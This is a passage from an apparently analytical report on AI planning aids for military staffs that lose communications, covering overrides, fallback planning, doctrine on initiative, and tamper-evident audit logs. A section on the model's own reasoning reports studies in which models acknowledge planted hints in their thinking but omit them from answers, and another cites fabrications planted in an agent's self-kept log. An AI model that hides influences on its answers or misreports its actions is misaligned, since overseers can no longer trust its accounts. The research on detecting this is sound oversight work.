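Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that planners should try to break the models as part of their own training, so that they see the failures for themselves. CSET recommends thorough training for operators on what a system can and can't do, formal qualifications for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of units. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record suggests a simpler step, which is to tell reviewers how well the aid has performed under the conditions they are in. An aid with an excellent record on live data may have no record on data that is eight hours old, and the screen could show reviewers this difference.

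Instructors could combine training with measurement by planting faults in the aid's plans. If they plant ten and the staff finds six with the radios on and four with them off, the unit has its own rough figures for $d$. The staff can also learn from the four faults it found with the radios off and the six it missed.

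## Overriding the aid and working without it

A staff that finds a flaw in the aid's plan can reject the plan, edit it, withdraw orders already sent, or switch the aid off. A cut-off headquarters can do most of this alone, but it can withdraw an order only if it can reach the units that received it.

| Act | What it needs | What changes when the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a proposed plan | A decision, and time to make another plan | The commander has nobody outside to consult |
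| Edit the plan | Someone who knows what else depends on the change, and a fresh check | The staff has fewer sources for the check |
| Withdraw issued orders | Contact with every recipient, confirmation, and a replacement plan | It may be impossible |
| Switch the aid off | People and materials that can do its work | Other units keep using their own copies |

Editing the aid's plan can easily produce a plan that nobody has checked. If the commander moves the tanks from Bridge Wolf to Bridge Bobcat, the crossing starts later, the fuel trucks need a different road and the artillery has to cover another stretch of bank. An officer who redraws only the tanks' arrow leaves the rest of the plan written for Wolf. If she types the correction and a language model rewrites the plan, the model may also change lines she was happy with. She needs to compare the two versions line by line and run the checks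 again on the whole plan.

Rejecting a plan is easy only until the orders go out. If the aid also writes and transmits the orders, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco envisage, a mistaken approval can result in four mistaken orders within seconds. Requiring an officer to release the orders separately gives the staff a few minutes to reconsider.

An intermittent link creates another problem, because the software may queue an order that the commander approves while the radio is down. If he then rejects the plan, the radio will still send the order as soon as the link returns unless someone deletes it from the queue.

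Switching the aid off does not cancel orders already issued. It may also remove things the staff didn't think of as part of the aid, such as the map display or the list of which units hold which version of the order. The staff should copy the map and the list onto paper while the screen still works.

### Recalling half a plan

Suppose TigerClaw's brigade has sent a plan to four battalions, which will cross the river together at 0500 behind smoke and artillery fire. At 0300 the brigade staff discovers that the aid used an old ammunition count. The guns won't have enough shells until a resupply arrives at 0630, so the attack should wait until 0700. But the brigade can reach only two of the battalions.

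The brigade can recall those two or let all four continue. There would have been a third possibility if the original order had contained a condition under which each battalion delays by itself. With invented losses, the outcomes might look like this:

| Choice | Battalions crossing at 0500 | Battalions crossing at 0700 | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let all four continue | 4, losing 6 each | None | 24 |
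| Recall the two in reach | 2, losing 15 each | 2, losing 4 each | 38 |
| Condition in the order | None | 4, losing 2 each | 8 |

Recalling two battalions is worse than recalling none, because the enemy can concentrate on the two that cross alone and is alert when the others arrive. More generally, let $n$ battalions hold the flawed plan and let the brigade reach $k$ of them. If all carry on together, each loses $e$. A recalled battalion loses $r$, and a battalion that carries on without the others loses an extra $s$. A partial recall is worse than none when

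$$(n-k)(e+s) + kr > ne, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{k}{n-k}(e-r).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 and $s$ is 9. Reaching a third battalion would raise the threshold to 6, but the brigade would still lose 27 vehicles, three more than if it had said nothing.

The result depends on how much the battalions rely on each other. If the flaw were a badly placed fuel point for each battalion, $s$ would be close to zero, and the brigade should warn whoever it can. ADP 6-0, *Mission Command* (2019), the Army's doctrine on command, lists river crossings, breaches and air assaults among the operations that may need close synchronisation and tighter control, while a pursuit leaves more room for initiative. So partial recall is most dangerous in the kind of operation TigerClaw is conducting.

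Before it settles for a split attack, the brigade can try to relay the message to the other battalions through the two it can still reach, or send a courier, who may get through in two hours. If neither works, the brigade can keep the timing unchanged and warn the two battalions that artillery support will be limited, so that they use their own mortars for smoke.

The brigade also needs to know which units have received a recall. A battalion may get the message while its reply never arrives, and the brigade will then plan as if the battalion were still coming. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no number of confirmations over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they will act together.

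### Conditions agreed in advance

The condition in the last row of the table could be: "Cross at 0500 if smoke covers the far bank at 0455. If it doesn't, stay hidden and cross at 0700." If the brigade can still reach its guns by field telephone, it can tell them not to fire the smoke, and all four battalions will then wait until 0700 without receiving a message.

The Army calls a planned alternative of this kind a branch. ADP 6-0 advises commanders to spend their time on branches, and on sequels for the next phase, instead of on details that subordinates can handle. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* describes distributed control as giving subordinate commanders the authority to run the command process themselves. A written condition gives a subordinate that authority for one decision, within limits set beforehand.

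A condition works only if every unit reads it the same way. If each battalion judges the smoke correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all four get it right is $p^4$. At $p = 0.95$ that is 81%, leaving a 19% chance that at least one gets it wrong. A patch of river fog might be enough to cause such a mistake. A signal that everyone can see, such as a flare of an agreed colour, is harder to misread, although the enemy can fire flares too.

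Each yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of versions of the plan, so three conditions produce eight, more than a tired captain can remember. Modern War Institute's *Prologue*, a piece of fiction, has a good example of a simple condition: if jamming starts, aircraft separate by time and altitude, and updates to the air plan come on the half hour. While the link still works, an aid could help the staff choose conditions by listing the assumptions that would ruin the plan if false. In this case the ammunition count should have been near the top of the list.

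### When a subordinate may depart from the plan

No order can provide for every surprise, and mission command is meant to cover those an order misses. ADP 6-0 makes initiative a duty. Subordinates "must depart from their orders" when they can't contact their commander, or when a fleeting opportunity leaves too little time to ask.

The text surrounding that sentence requires subordinates to follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, so a unit should not improvise merely because its communications are jammed. Subordinates must then consider whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of desynchronising the operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. They report what they have done when they can.

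At 0500, the commander of one of the two battalions that the brigade can't reach sees no smoke and hears very little artillery. Her order contains no condition. Waiting would serve the brigade's intent if her neighbours also wait, but it would abandon them if they cross. She knows from the intent what the brigade wants to achieve, but she also needs to know what the other battalions will do. Acting on her own initiative without that knowledge can be dangerous. A blog's summary of Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026) reports that when jamming deprived units of their shared map in Army wargames, they made uncoordinated moves and the opposing force picked them off one at a time.

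Sometimes there is little coordination left to lose. The doctrine's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found nearby and cut communications lines, and German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the true figure. The groups could act on their own without upsetting a synchronised plan because the wind had already disrupted it.

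The same duties apply to a plan that software drafted. Once a commander has approved it and signed the order, it is his order, and a captain must follow it or depart from it on the usual grounds. But she may find it harder to judge when to depart. Mission orders emphasize the purpose of each task. If the aid has placed her company on a hill and no one has written down why, she can't tell whether leaving would expose a neighbouring unit. The staff should therefore issue only tasks whose purpose a staff officer can explain.

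She may also have her own aid, on a laptop in her vehicle, that proposes a different plan. The doctrine lets her use her judgement, and she can consult the aid as she would a map. She still has to weigh the effect on her neighbours herself, especially since the aid may have no information about them. Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) reports the Air Force's warning that mission command doesn't authorise unnecessary risks or decisions outside the commander's legal authorities. Those limits still apply when she follows a software recommendation.

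She also cannot safely stay with the original plan just because a good machine produced it. The doctrine quotes a 1941 field manual that says inaction deserves "more severe censure" than an error of judgement in acting. Armies may have to repeat this often, because research cited in the previous section suggests that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

This freedom becomes less reliable the longer a unit is alone. Air Force doctrine quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine holds that subordinates who share an understanding of the situation can decide well even after losing contact with higher echelons, but the Army's text calls shared understanding perishable. Ten minutes after the link fails, a captain probably has a good idea of what her commander would want, but after two days she may be following an intent he has changed.

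### Can an aid follow intent?

An aid can produce a plan that serves the commander's intent if someone has entered that intent. The doctrine requires more of an officer, who must notice when her orders no longer fit the situation, decide to depart from them, and answer for that decision. It allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility, so a commander who lets an aid choose is still accountable for the choice.

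Ulysses Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman, which the doctrine reprints, are an example of how following intent works. Grant told Sherman what he wanted done, chiefly breaking up Joseph Johnston's army, and left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and, because he understood why his part mattered to the whole campaign, added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies.

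A language model could write a similar reply, but its wording would prove little. The staff can test the aid better by changing the situation so that the task and the purpose conflict. TigerClaw's task is to seize Lion, and its purpose is to open the far bank for the brigade. The staff can tell the aid that Lion is empty and the enemy is about to destroy the last bridge that can carry tanks. If the aid still sends everything to Lion, it is planning for the task alone. If it protects the bridge, it has passed one test, and the staff should try others.

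### More initiative or more central control

Officers disagree about AI's broader effect on mission command. Colonel Adam Ropelewski, writing in Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), argues that AI can strengthen initiative by improving shared understanding and reducing the mental load on commanders and staffs. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* similarly argues that AI can condense large volumes of battlefield information while preserving the autonomy of frontline commanders. A company commander with a local aid might, for instance, be able to compare three routes in the time she used to spend on one, without asking battalion for help.

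Major Robert Rose, in the same issue of the journal, thinks the technology instead encourages central control. He writes that new systems have long made headquarters think they can see through the fog of war, which tempts them to micromanage. They then demand more data, and subordinates spend their time reporting. He would have each level make its own decisions and send up only the few facts that a commander needs for a decision he has already foreseen. He also points out that computer simulations reward central control because they contain no thinking subordinates, so a simulator used to score an aid's plans may favor centralized ones.

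Neither article measures whether units with AI delegate more or less, so this is mostly a disagreement between informed opinions. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them by recommending that the Air Force share information closely across the force but leave decisions to subordinate commanders within the commander's intent. Software could handle the sharing without making those decisions. In practice, though, a headquarters that can see everything has to hold back from making its subordinates' decisions, and it has little reason to practise this while the links work.

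If the brigade's aid has been writing detailed instructions for every company, the captains will have had little practice at making their own decisions when the link is lost and the instructions stop. Ropelewski warns of a similar risk, that subordinate commanders might default to algorithmic advice, and suggests that the Army's combat training centres assess how heavily units rely on it.

### Reverting in steps

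Returning to manual planning works best when the staff has decided beforehand what will trigger it. Otherwise someone has to persuade colleagues, perhaps late at night, that the aid has become unreliable, and those colleagues would probably prefer not to plan by hand.

Armies already have a model in the PACE plan for communications, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method. Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025) gives a worked example for a division, though it is not doctrine. The division moves from its primary network to the alternate after missing two radio checks in a row, fifteen minutes apart, or after losing more than half of all data packets for ten minutes. The last method is couriers, who carry one-line orders and printed grid references authenticated by a unit stamp or an ink signature. Under the card, the division commander or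 the executive officer can order certain systems rolled back.

A similar list for a planning aid might look like this, with limits that each unit would set for itself:

| Level | How the staff plans | When it moves down |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Full aid with live data | The link stays down for ten minutes |
| Alternate | Local model with cached data | Key reports pass their age limit, two plans in a row fail a hard check, or the model's version isn't on the unit's tested list |
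| Contingency | Spreadsheets, a validator and plans prepared earlier, with no new machine drafts | The hardware fails, or the staff finds serious errors in its database |
| Emergency | Map, pencil and runner | |

The age limit should depend on the plan. If a plan can tolerate 2 km of enemy movement and the enemy moves at 5 km/h, the limit is the 24 minutes worked out earlier, whereas a plan that depends mainly on the terrain can last for days. An unknown version, for example on a laptop borrowed from a neighbour, matters because the staff no longer knows which mistakes to expect.

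Requiring two failed checks in a row reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. If 10% of plans fail when the aid is working normally and 60% fail once its data has gone bad, a single failure is weak evidence of bad data. Assuming that failures are independent, two in a row happen 1% of the time when the aid is working normally and 36% of the time when its data is bad. A staff using this rule will rarely abandon a working aid, but it may draft several more plans with a faulty one before dropping it.

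Each step down to a simpler method adds work. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), a US government guide, notes that people may have to write a message out, hand it to someone else to transmit, and copy it into digital form at the other end. Planning with simpler tools also takes more work, so when time is limited, a staff has to scale back the plan as well as the toolset. A staff with only a pencil and a map may have time for just one course of action and a sketch.

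Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the Army's I Corps, said in August 2026 that sequential PACE plans "are dead", according to Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026). An enemy who jams many bands at once defeats a plan in which soldiers try one radio after another by hand. McFarlane wants networks that split data into fragments and send them over several routes simultaneously. Backups have failed together before. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) cites the Bravo Two Zero patrol of 1991, which lost both satellite and high-frequency radio, and a friendly-fire incident at Nasiriyah in 2003 after FM and satellite links failed.

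This objection applies less to planning tools, because staff can still plan on paper when communications are jammed. But the tools can still fail together. The local model, the validator and the spreadsheets may all be on one laptop with one battery, and a wrong bridge entry may also be on the paper map. The staff should also be free to switch to paper without trying every other level first.

Working without the aid is much easier if the paper map is already up to date. Marking it for five minutes every half hour takes an hour out of every six, which is a lot for a small staff. But rebuilding the picture from memory after the laptop dies might take longer, and the staff would have to do it when they could least spare the time. Returning to the aid also needs care. If the staff has moved two companies on paper, someone must enter the moves before the aid drafts anything, or its plan will be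 based on outdated positions.

### Skill loss and manual practice

The emergency level assumes that officers can still plan by hand. Rose offers some evidence that manual planning can be fast. German division commanders in the Second World War issued orders within two hours of receiving theirs, and brigades in Britain's Fourteenth Army in Burma had staffs of a major, a captain, a few clerks and some liaison officers. American brigades now have larger staffs and far more software, yet Rose says they struggle to issue orders within 24 hours.

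Wartime staffs planned constantly, wrote short orders, and had no drones or cyber units to coordinate, so this comparison can't show that software made planning slow. It does suggest that practice and brevity matter a good deal, and a cut-off staff can have both if it trains for them.

American staffs may not have lost much manual planning skill to AI so far, because many barely use it for planning. Rose reports that he saw no unit use AI for the military decision-making process during his time at the combat training centres. He also cites a colleague who observed ten brigades with AI software and found that all of them still relied on analogue tools. Those brigades would presumably cope with losing the software. Their successors are a greater concern, because they may learn to plan with an aid from the start. No study yet seems to have followed a planning staff over time to see how quickly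 its manual skills fade.

Artillery units have dealt with the same problem for longer. Captain Christine Hogestyn, also in Modern War Journal, describes howitzer crews in an exercise who received firing data from new AI-enabled software before they had finished setting the gun in place. She argues that crews must still practise manual gunnery and laying their guns by hand, and says artillery units already treat such missions as a fundamental part of training. Planning staffs could do the same by producing one complete order with the aid off in every exercise.

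Staffs should time themselves when they plan without the aid, because impressions are unreliable. Rose recounts a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may not hold today. But a staff that has never timed a manual plan doesn't know how much time to keep in reserve for one, or whether its aid is saving any.

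### Using the aid more, or less, when isolated

An isolated staff has reason to lean on its aid because it has lost the people it would normally ask. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes an exercise in which 61 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College played the staff of a division. One medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection played the corps above them. A language model loaded with doctrine and the exercise's orders enabled that officer to give the division guidance and enemy updates every day. When the instructors had a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the model generated two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the two divisions. A battalion that can't reach its brigade could benefit from questions like these.

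But the exercise differed from real isolation because the enemy was imaginary. The model could make up the enemy's losses, and whatever the instructors accepted became true. TigerClaw's brigade is real and is somewhere behind the ridge, so the aid's account of what it did overnight could be plausible but completely wrong.

The way old output was reused is more worrying. By the third day, after the model's own summaries had been fed back into the system, it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. The article presents this as its most significant discovery. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes much the same practice as a danger, because without continuous validation against the outside world, a system reinforces its own assumptions and commanders mistake its coherence for truth. If 5% of a summary's remaining correct statements became false each time it was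 fed back, only about 77% of the original ones would still be correct after five rounds. The *Small Wars Journal* article itself warns of plausible errors and of long, shallow products, and it reports that summaries grew from three pages to an average of 20.

It is fairer, though, to compare the cut-off aid with a tired staff working from a map and the same old reports than with the same aid on a good link. An officer who writes "seen 2200" beside an enemy symbol will at least remember how old the sighting is, but she may get the fuel arithmetic wrong.

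It makes sense to use the aid more for some jobs and less for others. Rose recommends AI for repetitive staff products that people can check easily. One example is a table showing which sensors watch which areas, which an intelligence team may need well over an hour to rearrange by hand. Having the aid do this work is more valuable when a staff is short of people, and the work doesn't depend on news from outside. The aid should do less of anything that depends on where the enemy is now or what the brigade intends, and the staff should keep the aid's output out of the database unless a person has confirmed it. If a scout returns with the first report in eight hours, the aid can take on more again, beginning with the part of the river that the scout has seen.

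## Recording and auditing plans made offline

Suppose TigerClaw's tanks do run into the neighbouring battalion's fuel trucks at Bridge Bobcat, and an investigator arrives a week later. By then the officers have slept, compared stories and started another operation, so she can't rely on their memories alone. She needs a written record, but no remote server has one because the battalion was cut off.

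A minimal record of that night's replanning, arranged by the questions it has to answer, might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which model? | Aid version 4.2, with the model file's fingerprint and its settings |
| Which data, and how old? | Wolf: down, seen 0300. Bobcat: standing, 70 tonnes, seen 1740 the day before. Enemy artillery: seen 2210 |
| What instructions? | Commander's intent as entered at 1900. Request at 0320: "Move the tanks off Wolf, keep 0500" |
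| What did it propose? | Draft at 0322: tanks cross Bobcat 0500–0518, own fuel trucks at 0530. Two other routes ruled out, with reasons |
| What did the checks find? | No rule broken. One unknown: the neighbour's use of Bobcat |
| What did people change? | Operations officer moved the fuel trucks to 0545 at 0341, "leave a gap for recovery vehicles" |
| Who approved it, and when? | Battalion commander, 0352. Orders released 0358 |

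The investigator can see that the aid had the right information about Wolf, and that the last sighting of Bobcat was nearly ten hours old. The aid displayed a warning that it had no information about the neighbour's plans. The commander approved the crossing half an hour after the draft appeared, and he may have had no way to ask the neighbour. The investigator can tell from the record that the warning was on the screen, but not whether the commander read it.

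Software for recording AI agents uses similar entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes storing who approved an action, when, and the exact request the approver saw. It recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the person to the specific action. The signature matters when four officers in a command vehicle share a laptop, because an ordinary log would record only whose account was logged in.

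### How a hash chain works

An honest record is of little use if someone can quietly change it afterwards. A hash function $H$ turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string is 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

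$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$th record and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value.

Suppose the log has five entries: the data (1), the draft with its warning (2), the operations officer's edit (3), the approval (4) and the release (5). If someone later deletes the warning, entry 2 no longer produces the stored $h_2$. They can replace $h_2$ with the correct hash of the altered text, but then $h_3$ no longer matches, because the laptop calculated it from the old $h_2$. Anyone who recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the mismatch.

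However, someone who controls the laptop can recalculate everything from $h_2$ to $h_5$ in a fraction of a second, and the altered log will then pass the test. He can also delete entries 4 and 5, and the remaining three will still form a valid chain with no sign that any are missing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access-control system for AI agents, acknowledges that only an external copy of a recent hash can expose a complete rewrite.

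The battalion should therefore give a recent hash to someone else. The hash is 64 letters and digits long, so it fits in one text message to a neighbouring unit whenever a link is available. Otherwise, the staff can print $h_4$ at the foot of the order to the companies, or hand it to a supply driver on a slip of paper. The investigator can compare that copy with the laptop's log. If someone has rewritten or cut short the first four entries, the hash in the log will be different or missing. An enemy who intercepts the hash can't reconstruct the plan from it, but may locate the transmitter.

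A shared hash protects only the entries written before it. If the battalion shares a hash every two hours, up to two hours of entries are open to tampering at any time. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the log also can't guarantee that new entries are true once an intruder controls the machine. Their system publishes its hashes on a public blockchain, which a cut-off battalion can't reach. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper, and an army can name one before the operation.

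A log may be incomplete even if its hash chain is intact. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept of its own activity. Hash-chaining that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. For a planning aid, the laptop's operating system or the radio could keep the outside log. Neither would record an officer redrawing a route in pencil and telling a captain about it, so the investigator should also compare the aid's log with the orders the companies received.

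### Clocks, storage and capture

A typical quartz clock might gain or lose 20 seconds in a million, or about 1.7 seconds a day, which hardly matters for a river crossing. Larger errors come from a dead battery that resets the clock, a false satellite signal, or an officer who enters local time when everyone else uses Greenwich time. Bindschaedler and colleagues also number each entry with a counter, which preserves the order within one log even if the clock is wrong.

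An exchanged hash can show which of two entries on different laptops came first, which a counter can't do. If TigerClaw's entry 41 contains the hash of the neighbour's entry 17, the neighbour must have written entry 17 before TigerClaw wrote entry 41, whatever either clock showed.

The text of a plan takes up little storage, but the data behind it can take up a lot. If a snapshot of the map and imagery is 500 MB and the staff makes 40 drafts a day, saving a full snapshot each time fills a 500 GB drive in 25 days. The aid can instead save one full snapshot and then only the changes. The unit also has to decide in advance what happens when the drive is full. An aid that stops planning could be disastrous during an attack, and one that overwrites its oldest entries may erase the record of the assumptions behind the operation. It would be better to delete old imagery first and record the deletion.

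The hash held by the neighbour can confirm that a surviving copy of the log is genuine, but it can't restore the log if a shell destroys the laptop. The battalion therefore needs to send out copies of the log itself, perhaps on an encrypted drive with the nightly supply run.

The enemy could also capture the log. It contains the commander's intent, the rejected plans and a list of things the staff didn't know, so it may be more useful to the enemy than the order. Encryption helps if the enemy doesn't also capture the key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But all the keys derive from one master secret, so an enemy who captured a laptop that stored it unprotected could read every entry. In aiAuthZ's design, the contents of old entries can be made permanently unreadable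 without breaking the chain, because the chain covers hashes of the contents.

### Merging logs after contact returns

When TigerClaw and its neighbour reconnect, their planning aids need a single current picture of the bridges, but auditors also need the two pictures the units had while they were cut off. The neighbour's picture wrongly listed Wolf as standing, which explains why the neighbour sent its fuel trucks over Bobcat. If the software also replaces that entry in the log with the scouts' report, auditors will see no reason for the neighbour's plan.

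The two battalions should therefore keep both chains intact and add a joint entry with the last hash of each. They can build a combined timeline as a separate document. If TigerClaw's clock reads 0700 on reconnection while the neighbour's reads 0707, the investigator can shift one set of times by seven minutes, provided neither clock jumped during the night. She should mark the shifted times as estimates.

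One laptop can also produce two logs. Suppose its drive fails at 0200, the staff restores Monday's backup on a spare, and someone later recovers the original drive. Both logs are valid chains that share their early entries and then diverge. This looks the same as a fraud in which someone shows different logs to different people. If the staff noted the restoration at the time and sent the note to another unit with the next hash, that record would show that the split was innocent.

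### Running the plan again

An investigator may want to give the aid the same inputs again to see whether it produces the same plan. She needs the exact model file, with its numbers rounded the same way, and the surrounding software, system prompt, settings and data as they were when the aid made the plan. The battalion can log the file's hash while an archive at home keeps the file. In this respect a local model is easier to audit than a cloud model, which the vendor may have withdrawn before the investigation.

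Even with all this, the output may differ. Language models often choose at random among likely words. An investigator can repeat the same choices if the log contains the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. She could also use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely word. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding still gave different outputs across 12 combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size.

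Because of rounding, the same model can produce different plans from the same input on different machines. A computer that rounded every result to a whole number would calculate $(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4$ as 1000, but $1000 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ as 1001. Real hardware rounds much more finely, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly, and different machines add numbers in different orders. If the bridge names "Bobcat" and "Badger" are almost equally likely as the next word, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the plan will follow from that choice.

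More precise arithmetic helped a lot in that study but used more memory. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specially written code that can make repeated runs identical even when a server processes many users' requests together. A local model with one user avoids much of that problem, but if the original laptop burned, the investigator may have to use a different graphics card, which can also change the output. A replay that produces a different plan is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

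Replay is more useful for testing causes. The investigator can run the aid twenty times with the original data and twenty times with a recent sighting of Bobcat. If the route changes only in the second set, she has good reason to think the old sighting influenced it. The logged draft remains the evidence of what the aid proposed that night.

### The model's own account of its reasons

A recorder can capture what went into the model and what came out, but not what happened in between. If the aid wrote "Bobcat is preferred because of its capacity", the log should therefore keep the sentence as part of the output, but only as a claim about the model's reasons.

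Researchers test such claims by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint was a line before each question saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, picked at random from those the model hadn't chosen without the hint. When a model switches to the hinted answer, researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that a 2025 Anthropic study found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, in models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

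Many models now write out a "thinking" text before their answer, and it is often more revealing than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that 87.5% of thinking texts acknowledged a hint the model had been given, compared with 28.6% of answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger sibling of the model behind EdgeRunner 20B, acknowledged the hints in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its answers, so an officer who read only the answers would not have known about the hints.

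These figures come from keyword searches, so they are rough. *Lie to Me* also graded faithfulness in two ways, which gave overall rates of 70% and 83% for the same material. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so a missing mention doesn't prove the model hid anything.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the thinking text out of their records because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns and a provider may ban logging it. The case for saving it is stronger with a local planning aid, because the thinking text may mention an influence that the answer omits. If it mentions a note that the colonel likes Bobcat, the investigator can test the note's influence by replaying the request without it and checking whether the aid still chooses the bridge.

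### Flight recorders and after-action reviews

Aviation has kept automatic records for decades. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a large airliner carries one recorder for voices and other sounds in the cockpit and another for measurements such as altitude and speed. The aid's log resembles the second recorder. It won't include the argument in the command vehicle about whether to trust the old sighting of Bobcat unless the battalion also records its officers' voices, which the officers may dislike.

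Recorders can overwrite what investigators need. *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that US accident investigators listed nearly three dozen events in which a two-hour cockpit voice recording was too short. In 2026, US regulators raised the requirement for new aircraft to 25 hours (*Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). A battle plan may rest on an assumption someone typed in three days earlier, so the planning aid's log has to cover more than 25 hours.

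Armies rely more on discussion. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes the review as a professional discussion in which soldiers discover for themselves what happened in a training event and how to improve. A facilitator sets out the plan and then leads a discussion of what took place. The aid's log could settle arguments about times and versions of the plan, while the officers explain what they thought they were doing. But they may be less candid if they expect an investigator to use the same log to assign blame.

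### Record-keeping requirements

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), a memo from its chief information officer, already covers much of the table above. It requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs, iterations and feedback in a form that people can trace and audit. Because this duty falls on the system's owner, the battalion shouldn't have to build its own recorder. The memo contains no special procedure for offline units.

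The rules are less clear about how long the records must be kept. The memo requires owners to retain all user interactions as official records, but it also tells them to identify which parts qualify as records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) makes an audit trail's status depend on its use, so retaining one doesn't make it a federal record, but using it in an investigation does. The National Archives also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create the next one. If an agency classed the aid's drafts as intermediary records, it could delete them as soon as the order existed, and the investigator couldn't tell the aid's choices from the operations officer's.

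The AI policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) explicitly covers course-of-action tools. The MOD's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) requires products made with AI to be labelled, and requires a record of where data came from up to the point when the AI received them. It also recommends identifying the other information sources available to an operator advised by AI, to show how much influence the AI may have had. Those clauses would help establish the age and origin of the Bobcat report, but not who changed the route. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site.

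### The burden in combat

Staff in battle have good reason to resent paperwork, and rules alone have not ensured that records are kept. ProPublica's *Lost to History*, a joint investigation with the *Seattle Times*, reports that commanders ordered units to preserve their records at the start of the Iraq war. Army historians later found at least 15 brigades that had served there between 2003 and 2008 with no field records on hand, and five more that had served in Afghanistan. "Something just had to fall off the plate," a former records manager said. One veteran spent five years fighting for disability benefits because the Army had no record of his time in combat.

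The usual reply is that software can do the recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage for each event. A thousand events a day would add about a twentieth of a second of delay and take up half a megabyte, plus storage for the plans themselves. These measurements come from a prototype running synthetic tasks, but even if a real system were a hundred times slower, the delay would be about five seconds a day.

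This reply is convincing for everything that passes through the laptop. But software can't record why an officer changed a route unless she enters the reason. Explaining 15 changes a day at 20 seconds each would take five minutes, which seems manageable if the aid requires reasons only when someone changes an approved plan or overrides a warning. A staff that has reverted to paper also has to keep its own record, perhaps by photographing the map and noting the time whenever the commander approves something.

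Many of the Iraq records were lost after they had been made. ProPublica found that some commanders had units wipe their hard drives before going home, to protect secrets. In 2009, after new guidelines on safeguarding records came out, a National Guard brigade was ordered to erase its drives so that replacement troops could use the computers. Automatic capture would not have saved those records. To preserve its log, a battalion has to send a copy to an archive and confirm that the archive can read it before anyone erases the laptop for the next unit.

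## What doctrine, policy and law require

The record-keeping rules specify what a battalion must save from its planning aid. It is harder to find rules on when the battalion may rely on the aid, or on what the aid must be able to do before a unit takes it to war. The best-known American rule covers weapons but not planning aids, and newer American policy mostly promotes faster adoption. A commander's firmest duties come from the law of war, which applies with or without communications.

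### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023 and binds the whole Department, including the military services and the combatant commands. This version may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the update was due by September 3. No update appeared to be public by early December, but the Department could have issued one without announcing it.

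The 2023 text governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before launching the weapon.

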